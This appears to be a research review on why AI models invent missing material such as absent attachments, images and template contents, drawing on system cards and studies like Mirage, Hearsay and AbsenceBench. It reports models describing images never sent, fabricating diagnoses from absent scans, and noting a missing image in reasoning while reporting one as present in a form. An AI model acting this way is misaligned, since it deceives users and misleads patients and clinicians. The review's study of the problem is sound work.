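The test scores would be hard to apply even with a good estimate of how many requests lack their material, because Anthropic reports one figure for a set that mixes templates, attachments and conversations. A model could still score 91% if it almost always noticed an empty template slot but often accepted a false "as we discussed", or the reverse. A law firm that worries about failed uploads would need the score for attachments, and a company that sends letters from templates would need the one for templates.

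A score of 94% could mean that a model invents every time on 6% of the prompts, 6% of the time on every prompt, or something in between. One person who forgets an attachment faces the same risk at either extreme, but the difference matters when a request is repeated. If a company's broken template sends the same request 10,000 times, the model would invent either no letters or 10,000 in the first case, and about 600 in the second.

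## How often do models describe an image that was never sent?

The models that Anthropic compared in June invented something on 6% to 18% of its missing-reference prompts. Results for missing images vary far more. The share of replies that treat the image as present ranges from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the test and the model.

Researchers take questions written about an image, send them to a model without the image, and count the replies that answer anyway. If the question is "What is the license plate number shown?", any plate number in the reply is invented. Multiple-choice answers are harder to interpret. A model that picks option B may be describing a picture it never received, following a clue in the wording, or guessing and admitting it. Researchers have classified these cases differently, which probably explains some of the variation in reported rates.

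### Questions about charts, without the charts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a test that used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with every chart removed. OpenAI classified a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. By that definition, 87% of responses from o3, its previous reasoning model, were deceptive, compared with 9% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 Thinking on requests with important content removed, so the test was similar to part of its training.

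The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports results for two newer models and splits the prompts by how strictly they dictated the form of the answer, giving "Only output an integer" as an example of a strict rule.

| Output rules | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% | 54.5 points |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% | 19.9 points |

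Under strict output rules, GPT-5.2's rate rose back to o3's level. OpenAI said the rise was "partly driven" by the strict prompts. A model told to output only an integer can't also report that a chart is missing, and in such conflicts GPT-5.2 followed the format.

Under lenient rules, which gave the model more room to mention the missing chart, the rate still rose by 20 points. The strict rules can therefore account for about 35 of the 54.5 points, and OpenAI doesn't explain the rest. Even those 35 points depend partly on the model, because GPT-5.1 did no worse with the strict rules than without them. Something about GPT-5.2 made it more likely to put following the format ahead of mentioning the missing chart.

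A model told to output only an integer can still be honest by breaking the format to say that no image was sent. A program that expects a number will probably fail in a way that somebody notices if it receives a sentence, but it will store an invented 7.

The jump from 9% for GPT-5 Thinking to 34% for GPT-5.1 may not mean the model got worse. In August, OpenAI counted responses that it classified as deceptive, but in December it described the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer. A response like "I can't see a chart, but my guess is 4" attempts an answer without being deceptive. The two models scored almost the same on two other tests that appear in both cards: 11% and 9.4% with a broken browsing tool, and 17% and 17.6% on coding tasks. So either GPT-5.1 got worse mainly at handling missing images, or OpenAI changed what it counted. A December score for GPT-5 Thinking would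 show which, but the card doesn't include one.

By contrast, deception of any kind fell in production traffic, where presumably few requests concern a missing chart. OpenAI found it in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's.

The trend is hard to follow in later system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) estimates deception from a sample of user conversations and reports no missing-image result among its baseline safety evaluations. One discouraging finding is that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. OpenAI listed weaker context-seeking "when information may be missing" among the model's main faults.

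OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no missing-image test either. The company forecast misbehaviour by rerunning past ChatGPT conversations with the new model, and it excluded conversations with images or other media. A conversation whose image failed to upload might have been treated as text-only and kept in the sample, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for such cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two tests of deception, one on coding and one on a broken search tool. In the search test, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting failed in 77.8% of runs to mention that search was unavailable, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's results for tools and references suggest that this large improvement may not extend to missing charts.

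### Ninety-eight people in an empty photograph

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study from March, tested several companies' models with more everyday questions. Its test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, birds, floor plans and handwritten notes. The researchers sent each question with no image and no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to a few that could be read as general knowledge questions, such as one about the phase of the moon.

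In one study, a reply counted as a mirage if it described an image that did not exist and expressed no doubt about the image. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

Some of the replies are very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer. For one question about a celestial object, one model named Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. A user who asked two models might notice the problem because the answers conflict, but a user who saw only the Mars reply would find a competent description.

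GPT-5 judged whether each reply, including its own, mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted all other replies as mirages. Under this rule, "probably kidney tissue" is not a mirage, even if the reply never mentions that the slide is missing. A reply that gives only general advice about reading X-rays does count as one, even though it describes no particular X-ray. Such general replies are probably rare when the question asks for a plate number.

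The rate rose further when Asadi and colleagues added the type of instruction that testers often use, which included the sentence "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction repeats the false presupposition that there is visual evidence, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

Software that passes images to a model may include a line of text such as "Number of attachments: 1". When the prompt contained this more explicit cue but no image, models also described nonexistent images dramatically more often. The model then has to reconcile a direct statement that an image exists with an input that contains none.

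Asadi and colleagues used the developer interfaces for these counts. They noticed that models acknowledged a missing image more often in the companies' ordinary chat products, and suspected extra guardrails, though the products' system prompts could also explain it. The attachment line still produced similarly high rates in those products. A hospital or insurer that builds its own application on the developer interface would start without even this limited protection. If its software added the line when a user chose a file, without checking that the file arrived, every failed upload would recreate the worst condition in the study.

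### Diagnoses from no scan

To see what models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a description and a final diagnosis of five kinds of medical image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a skin mole. They made each request 200 times, with the attachment line but no image. "Normal" and the category for replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results. Diseases taken together were considerably more common, and they included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

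A bias toward disease is not very surprising, because the prompt asked for a diagnosis and medical images published with a diagnosis presumably tend to show something wrong. Models can also invent normal results, as in Phantom-0, where GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report on an absent chest X-ray and described clear lungs. A doctor who sees such a report may send a patient with pneumonia home, whereas an invented heart attack will lead to more tests.

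### High marks without the pictures

Because these invented readings draw on real knowledge, they are sometimes correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six widely used tests of image and video understanding, first normally and then with the images removed and the prompts unchanged. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual tests.

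That ratio doesn't account for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right with the images. Guessing at random without them, it would get about 50%, and so keep 71% of its accuracy. One of the six tests, on radiology, consists of yes-or-no questions. But luck can't explain all of the accuracy without images. On a microscopy test with options from A to E, where random guessing would get about 20%, GPT-5.1 got 456 of 1,042 questions right (44%) without the images and 61.5% with them.

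The ratio also does not measure a model's willingness to invent, because the prompts for several of the tests told the model to select exactly one answer. A model given that instruction is in much the same position as GPT-5.2 with its integers, and its accuracy shows only how much of the answer can be recovered from the text.

Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that could not process images and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it beat every leading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written, so a high score on ReXVQA is clearly poor evidence that any model can read an X-ray.

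The small model also wrote explanations that described visual findings, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A user therefore can't conclude from a fluent description that the model received an image.

The researchers proposed fixing the tests by discarding every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three tests, and GPT-5.1's microscopy score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below chance, which suggests that the filter overcorrects. If three models guessed independently at random from five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions, so many of the discarded questions may have been answered correctly by luck. The filter keeps only questions that all the compared models get wrong without the image, so Asadi and colleagues advise using scores on the remaining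 questions only to compare those models.

### Assuming an image, or admitting to a guess

A model that has no image can answer as if it had one, or it can guess openly. It has the same text either way, so one would expect about the same accuracy. Asadi and colleagues compared the two by giving GPT-5.1 questions from three tests without their images. In one condition they left the prompt unchanged. In the other they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should make its best guess from its knowledge and write its reason.

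GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt made clear that it was guessing. On the broadest of the three tests, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two. It also fell in most categories of the other two tests, which cover medicine and biology.

The researchers infer that the model works in at least two ways. When it guesses openly, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it behaves as though an image exists, it also draws on patterns from its training, including regularities in the tests themselves. In a side experiment consistent with this account, telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the test it was taking raised its accuracy without images.

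The added instruction mentioned the missing image, but it also asked for a guess and a written reason, and it appeared alongside an earlier instruction to answer from the image. Any of these other features could have lowered the score. A cleaner comparison would add only a statement that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of the mechanism is an inference, and they tested only one model this way.

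Test designers commonly look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model to guess without it, then drop the questions it gets right. If models do better when nobody mentions that the image is missing, whatever the reason, this check misses some of the questions it is supposed to catch.

### Who is asking about the mole

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) took the medical prompt from the Stanford study, including its attachment line, and added a sentence about the patient, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." There were 12 profiles, combining two ages (32 and 65), two sexes and three descriptions of race (white, Black and brown), plus a version with no profile. Vohra sent each version to three models, 100 times each for a chest X-ray, a brain MRI and a skin mole. None of the 11,700 requests included an image.

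The models had to fill in a form that software can read, with one field for whether an image was present and another for the diagnosis, which they could leave empty. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), an article from Vohra's university, reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases and declined to give one in the rest.

The 18% is an average across three models with very different rates. Vohra's rates for each model and profile imply that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in nearly half of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in about 4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in under 1%. Including a fourth model could have changed the average considerably. The comparison is also slightly uneven because GPT-5.4 and Gemini ran with reasoning at a medium setting, while Claude ran without extended reasoning, which Anthropic's interface turns off when a developer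 forces this kind of output.

The profile changed how often GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis and which one it gave. With no profile, it invented a diagnosis for 11% of the missing X-rays and 19% of the missing mole images. With a profile, it did so about half the time on average for both kinds of image. The table shows the most common invented diagnosis for some of the profiles, and how many of 100 replies gave it.

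| Profile | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pneumonia, 7% | Meningioma, 1% | Harmless mole, 16% |
| White man, 32 | Collapsed lung, 54% | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Harmless mole, 47% |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Neurosarcoidosis, 34% | Harmless mole, 43% |
| White man, 65 | Chronic obstructive lung disease, 41% | Glioma, 63% | Melanoma, 40% |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Meningioma, 61% | Seborrheic keratosis, 47% |

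Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and neurosarcoidosis is the same disease in the nervous system. Gliomas and meningiomas are tumours. The last column is perhaps the most worrying, because GPT-5.4 usually invented a dangerous cancer for older white patients and a harmless growth for older Black and brown patients.

These patterns have some basis in medicine. As Vohra notes, melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the experiment can't separate prejudice absorbed in training from a fair knowledge of who gets which disease. But Claude diagnosed the 65-year-old white man's mole as melanoma in 94 of 100 replies, far more often than disease rates justify. Sapio cites a cancer centre's figure that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes melanoma, and although being older and white raises the risk, it doesn't raise it to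 anywhere near 94%.

In 62 of those 94 replies, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A person who read the reasoning would count such a reply as flagging the missing image, but a program that copied only the diagnosis field would enter melanoma in the patient's record. The program could not catch the error by checking the field for whether an image was present, because Claude marked it "true" in all 100 replies to this prompt. In the case that Vohra examined most closely, the young Black man's X-ray, none of GPT-5.4's 77 diagnoses came with any mention of a missing image.

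### How 9%, 18% and over 60% can all be right

| | CharXiv, August 2025 | Phantom-0, no added instructions | Patient profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | OpenAI | Asadi and colleagues | Vohra |
| Questions about | Scientific charts | 20 kinds of image | The user's own X-ray, MRI or mole |
| What counts | Responses classified as deceptive | Replies that mention no missing image and show no doubt | Any disease or finding in the diagnosis field |
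| Rate | 9% for GPT-5 Thinking | Over 60%, averaged over models | 18%, averaged over three models |

The three studies can grade the same reply differently. Suppose a model writes "I see no image, but at your age melanoma is a concern" and enters melanoma in the diagnosis field. Vohra would count that reply as an invention. It would pass on Phantom-0 and would probably pass in OpenAI's August test, though OpenAI does not describe its grading in enough detail to be certain. None of these studies graded one set of replies by all three standards, so it is unknown how much the choice of standard changes the counts.

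The evidence is much firmer where researchers changed one thing and held the rest constant. Strict output rules added 35 points for GPT-5.2 and nothing for GPT-5.1. An instruction to rely on visual evidence raised most models from the Phantom-0 average to above 90%. A one-sentence profile raised the number of melanomas Claude reported from 0 to 94. Each of these increases is larger than the gap between 9% and 18%, so that gap alone is no reason to think that one group of models is more honest than another.

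Other explanations are conjecture. Both Phantom-0 and OpenAI's test included GPT-5, but under different settings. Perhaps its training on requests with missing content carried over to charts better than to photographs of birds. *Mirage* also includes some runs with reasoning switched off or reduced, but it doesn't report an effect large enough to explain the difference.

The two Gemini results are the hardest to reconcile. Gemini 3 Pro usually produced a diagnosis in the Stanford runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did in Vohra's, although the two prompts shared most of their wording and both said that an image was attached. Google may have improved the model in between. Vohra's form may also have helped, since it included a direct question about whether an image was present and allowed an empty diagnosis. Neither paper tests both versions with both prompts. Vohra warns that the study's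 rates should not be compared with earlier ones because of the form and the line saying that an image was attached.

Changing one word in a prompt can affect the result as much as changing the model. In its worst case, Claude nearly always invented a diagnosis for a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole". When Vohra reran the test with "skin lesion" instead, Claude declined all 100 times. The same substitution hardly affected GPT-5.4, which gave an older brown woman the same harmless diagnosis in 62% of replies about a mole and 65% of replies about a lesion.

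## Why do models supply the missing material instead of noticing the gap?

Claude could presumably tell whether an image was present, since it diagnosed a "skin mole" more readily than a "skin lesion". Researchers have offered several explanations for why models invent missing material. More than one can be true, since one might explain where the behavior comes from and another why later training doesn't remove it. But each leads to predictions, and some of those already look doubtful.

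### A summary usually follows a request for one

Developers first train a language model to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes such a model as a probability distribution over sequences of words and word pieces. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first word, multiplied by the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. The model writes by picking each word according to these probabilities.

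Suppose a model learns from 1,000 email exchanges that were archived without their attachments. Each exchange begins "Summarize the attached report." In 950 of them, the reply begins "The report shows revenue", because the writer had the file. In the other 50, it begins "I see no attachment". Of the 950 summaries, 570 continue with "rose" and 380 with "fell".

A model that has learned these proportions perfectly starts its reply with "The" 95% of the time and with "I" 5% of the time. Once it has written "The report shows revenue", the next word is "rose" with probability 570/950, or 60%. In 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% of its replies, it therefore writes that revenue rose, although it has never seen a report. The 60% describes the companies in the archive, not the user's company. Once the model has started with "The", it never mentions that the file is missing, because no exchange in the archive starts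 a summary and then does so.

This toy model invents the missing material because it predicts its archive as well as possible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* argues more generally that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. Real training text is more varied than the toy archive, and much of it presumably includes the document being discussed. A real model can therefore learn that summaries reuse the words of a nearby text, but it may see few examples of what to write when that text is missing.

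Some of the results on missing images fit this account. The line "Number of attachments: 1" makes a description a more likely continuation, and models that received it described absent images far more often. But a model that treated the line as true would behave the same way.

The continuation account is less able to explain differences between models that presumably learned from similar text. GPT-5 Thinking gave far fewer deceptive answers about missing charts than o3 did, after OpenAI had trained the newer model on requests with missing content. Continuation can explain how a model behaves at first, but later training evidently changes that behavior a great deal. A direct test would be to give a model requests that refer to missing files before that later training. If it asked for the file much more often than people in its training text did, that would be evidence against the account.

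### Searching for something that isn't there

Another explanation concerns how models process text. Most large language models use a design called the Transformer. Its attention mechanism draws on other words in the input as the model processes each one. For the current word, the model computes a query, a list of numbers representing what information would help. Each word it can draw on has a key, another list of numbers, representing the information that word holds. The better a key matches the query, the more its word contributes.

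In a model's attention mechanism, the contributions of the words always add up to 100%. If there are two words whose keys score 4 and 0, the standard formula weights them in proportion to e⁴ and e⁰, so the first gets about 98%. Without the first word, the second gets 100%, even though its score is still 0. A model could learn to recognize a poor match, but nothing in the text marks the gap.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models find missing text. In the poetry task, the model reads a complete poem of 100 to 1,000 lines and then a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted. The prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed. The other tasks use number sequences and pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. A simple program could solve all 4,302 problems by comparing the two versions.

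The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model listed (recall) with the share of its listed lines that were missing (precision). A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
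| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

No model scored above 40 on code changes. Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

The researchers suspected that attention was responsible, because a deleted line has no key for the model to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Marking the deletions with a row of ten underscores also helped.

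This result fits the attention hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. Markers also show a reader where to look, so they would help a person comparing two long poems. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis and didn't examine attention inside any model.

Results for newer models are scarce. In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models. However, *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a format for describing AI tests, includes a rerun with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning had scored 73.5 and 91.4. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind today's models. If it uses the same kind of attention as its predecessor, as seems likely, the lack of a key for missing text can't make omissions impossible to detect.

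Code remained hard, but for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 23 with a generic prompt and 45 with the original one. With the original prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines but listed 13.1 lines per code change, although only 3.8 were missing on average. Most of its errors were therefore false alarms, which a theory about overlooked gaps doesn't predict.

Models may still struggle to notice gaps when they have no complete version for comparison. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms. When a list lacked two answers, the models found the missing ones only 10% to 15% of the time. When nothing was missing, they proposed about 1.1 additions per list. More capable models proposed more additions but did not find more of the missing answers.

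*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies the attention explanation to models that check AI-written clinical notes. These judges can quote a false statement from a note but have no text to quote for an omission. A panel that checked the errors proposed by the judges confirmed 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses and 6.1% of the alleged omissions.

A wholly absent file should be easier to notice than any of these omissions. The user's request names the missing item, so the model doesn't have to work out what is missing. It also doesn't have to compare two texts line by line, because a four-word request with nothing after it looks different from one followed by thirty pages. Anthropic's models did avoid inventing the missing material on most prompts. On the other hand, the prompts in AbsenceBench told the models to look for gaps, and a user who wants a summary gives no such instruction.

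Unfilled template slots would be a good test of both accounts. A placeholder such as "{customer_letter}" gives attention something to match, much like the markers in AbsenceBench, so if missing keys are the problem, models should handle empty slots better than missing attachments. The continuation account predicts the same, since people seldom continue a text as though a visible placeholder were a letter. Finding this difference therefore wouldn't favour either account, but finding no difference would count against both. Anthropic's test includes both kinds of prompt but combines them in a single score.

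### Graders that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors first arise when a model learns to predict text, because it can't always distinguish false statements from true ones. The errors persist, they argue, because most tests give credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and developers optimize their models to do well on tests.

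Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty for wrong answers, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining even if the model has only a 1% chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a three-point penalty, only when it is more than 75% likely.

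OpenAI's web summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if each costs 0.05 points | 20.7 | 20.25 |
| Score if each costs one point | −4 | −51 |

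The last three rows are calculated from the percentages above them, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Subtracting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer is enough to put the other model ahead.

This analysis fits missing files less well than factual questions. A guess at somebody's birthday has a small chance of being right, but a made-up summary has almost no chance of matching a particular report. If graders compared the summary with the real report, it would score close to zero even without a penalty for wrong answers. The scoring explanation therefore needs one of two further assumptions. Graders might not check, for example because they see only a fluent reply and score it higher than a request for the file. Or models might learn to guess on questions where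 guessing raises their score, and then also guess when a file is missing.

Guessing does raise scores on many image tests, where models kept most of their usual accuracy without the images. Anthropic's explanation for Mythos 5 also resembles the second assumption. The company attributes both the model's better factual score and its invented material to a greater readiness to answer.

Anthropic's results cast doubt on the idea that a single readiness to answer explains both guessing at facts and inventing missing material. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 attempted more factual questions than Mythos Preview, generally getting more right and about as many wrong, yet it invented missing material three times as often. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained even less than Mythos 5 on factual questions but was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs. The two models'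 scores for inventing inputs come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but it seems a model can become more likely to guess at a fact and less likely to invent a file.

A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model on factual questions, penalizing wrong answers for only one copy, and then give both copies requests that refer to missing files. If the penalty changed scores on the factual questions but not how often the copies invented a file's contents, the habit of guessing would not be carrying over from factual questions to missing files.

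### Details that make an answer possible

Most real requests contain more detail than "Summarize the attached report." A user may mention the company, the quarter or the figure they care about, and a model can use a detail like this to write an answer even without the report needed to support it.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested models on arithmetic problems that lacked a fact needed for the answer. In one, Jones has 14 items to sell, but the problem gives no price. When asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the same model answered $42. The original problem supported neither premise, but only the price could be used to calculate the total.

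Madiraju gave four models 150 problems with each kind of premise. A reply counted as flagging if it stated that the question could not be answered from the information given, and as answering if it gave an answer anyway. Some replies did both.

| Model | Flagged, useless detail | Flagged, usable detail | Answered, useless detail | Answered, usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
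| Qwen 2.5 3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

The pattern also held when the premise concerned a person who didn't appear in the problem. The larger model in each family still showed a drop in flagging, but a smaller one. These models are small by current standards, so the drop might be much smaller in leading models.

Accepting the price isn't necessarily a mistake. Madiraju points out that $42 is the right answer if Jones does charge $3, and that accepting what the other person takes for granted is normal cooperation, as Lewis argued. Nobody had told the models to rely only on the original problem, so the experiment shows what makes a model check by default, but not whether it could check if asked.

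A less excusable error appeared in a version with encyclopedia passages, where models sometimes wrote that "the passage states" a figure that appeared only in the question. A user could easily take that as confirmation of the figure.

Madiraju also altered Gemma 4 E2B's own working by either deleting an intermediate value or replacing it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the calculation, the model still reached the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion, because it worked the value out again. After a replacement, it usually didn't recalculate, and it reached the right answer only 35% of the time. The model could have checked the wrong value against the problem, but it flagged such errors only 34% of the time.

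This suggests that a model is more likely to miss the absence of a report if the request is full of detail. "Summarize the attached report" gives it little to work with, but "Summarize the attached third-quarter report, and explain why the 12% rise in northern sales didn't reach profits" contains enough to fill a paragraph. The patient profiles had a similar effect, as GPT-5.4 diagnosed missing X-rays far more often when it had one. But age, sex and race are all relevant to a diagnosis. Testing a profile with an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's favourite colour, would show whether the detail has to be useful or whether any personal detail has the same effect.

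Models also invent material when a request contains almost no detail, so usable detail can't be the whole explanation. In Madiraju's experiment, the user made up the price and the model only multiplied it. A model that answers a bare request with "revenue rose 12%" has to make up the number itself.

### Rejecting a premise only when asked about it

A model may also detect the problem and go along with the request anyway. Anthropic tests for this by asking about a made-up concept in two ways, once directly and once in a question that assumes the concept exists. In April, Anthropic explained that it calls conflicting answers dishonest because the model gives the user what they seem to want instead of what it believes. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports honesty scores on this test of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

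"Dishonest" may be the wrong word, because the model may not hold the belief that the concept doesn't exist when it answers the indirect question. A direct question asks the model only to check whether the concept exists, whereas "How is X usually applied?" gives it a different task, which it may complete without checking. Some failures may also be due to ignorance, since a model that believes the concept is real in both cases also fails.

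Anthropic's June results also show that this skill doesn't carry over reliably to missing references. Mythos 5 came second of five models on the paired questions, ahead of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but both of those models beat it when the prompt referred to something absent. This may be because a model has to compare a fake concept with what it learned in training to reject it, but has to check its input to notice that a file is missing.

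Claude's invented melanoma diagnoses are better evidence that a model can notice a gap and still answer, because in most cases Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image. Vohra's form allowed an empty diagnosis, so Claude was not forced to answer by strict output rules, which can push a model to do so. GPT-5.1's lower accuracy when told to guess without an image is weaker evidence, since the wording of the instruction might explain it. In July, Anthropic reported a similar mismatch with facts. Opus 5 surprisingly often sounded confident in an answer when it was unsure.

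Researchers can also look inside a model for whatever makes it go along with a request. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons (the simple units that make up the network) whose activity is associated with hallucination. The researchers suspected that these neurons encode over-compliance, a general tendency to do what the prompt asks even when that is a mistake. They turned the neurons' activity down or up and ran four tests, which measured how often a model:

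- answered questions with false premises;
- followed misleading context;
- gave in to incorrect feedback from a user;
- complied with harmful instructions.

Adjusting the neurons changed how often models accepted false premises. If models invent missing material because they are over-compliant, turning the same neurons down should also make models ask for a missing file more often. None of the four tests involves a missing file, so this prediction is untested.

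The follow-up study *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination, and that suppressing them as a group affects accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But it found no evidence that these particular neurons are special. The selection method seems to pick a few representatives from larger groups of neurons that behave alike, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of factual questions. So neurons chosen this way may well have little to do with missing files.

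A more direct experiment would train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a document is present, and then run it while the model invents a summary. If the probe still detected that the document was missing, the model's internal activity would have reflected the gap, and the cause would have to lie in what the model did next. The attention explanation would look much stronger if the probe failed only when the model invented a summary.

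## How does memory across conversations change which references are plausible?

An empty chat doesn't rule out an earlier conversation if the product has a memory feature, which stores, summarizes or searches a user's earlier chats. Chatbot makers encourage users to refer to those chats. For example, Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* suggests typing "Let's continue where we left off with" followed by the name of a project.

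### How an earlier chat gets back into the input

The simplest design saves individual facts as notes and adds them to later chats, like the preference that Claude recorded on a Tuesday and still had on Thursday. ChatGPT's memory worked this way when OpenAI launched it in April 2024. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the model saved facts only after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", so it could seem to remember a few notes and nothing else from earlier chats.

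In other systems, a background process summarizes many of the user's chats in a single overview and revises it as new chats arrive. The software gives this overview to the model at the start of a chat. OpenAI added a process like this, which it calls dreaming, in April 2025 and released a more capable version in June 2026. An older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, updates its overview every 24 hours, so a plan that a user made with Claude at noon may be missing from the overview when they open a new chat at one o'clock.

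With a search tool, old chats stay out of the context window until a search retrieves them. The model writes a query, the software looks through the stored conversations, and the matching passages enter the context window as a tool result. Hermes, an open-source AI agent, works this way. It saves every conversation in a database with full-text search, according to Nous Research's *Sessions*. Hermes has a separate memory for key facts such as preferences and corrections, but Nous Research deliberately keeps raw discussion out of it, so the agent has to search to answer "Did we discuss X last week?"

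The design of a product's memory determines which requests it can handle. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gave a generic checklist. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and lights, and recommended a compatible part. A few saved facts were enough for that, and because the reply began by listing the equipment, the user could correct any mistake. "Make my second draft shorter" is harder to handle because it requires the draft's exact wording. Saved facts and overviews seldom preserve that, so the model would have to find the original text.

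### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry over

By late 2026, all three products could draw on earlier chats, but their rules differed. The table compares those rules, based on Anthropic's help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What later chats can use | Saved memories and past chats, plus files and connected apps on some plans | Topics that Claude saves during chats, plus a search of past chats on paid plans | Saved instructions, and insights that Gemini draws from past chats |
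| If the user deletes a chat | A saved memory from that chat can remain | Memory entries from that chat remain | Gemini stops using the chat to personalize replies |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Can use existing memories but can't add any | Stay out of memory, chat history and search | Stay out of memory, though Google keeps them for 72 hours |

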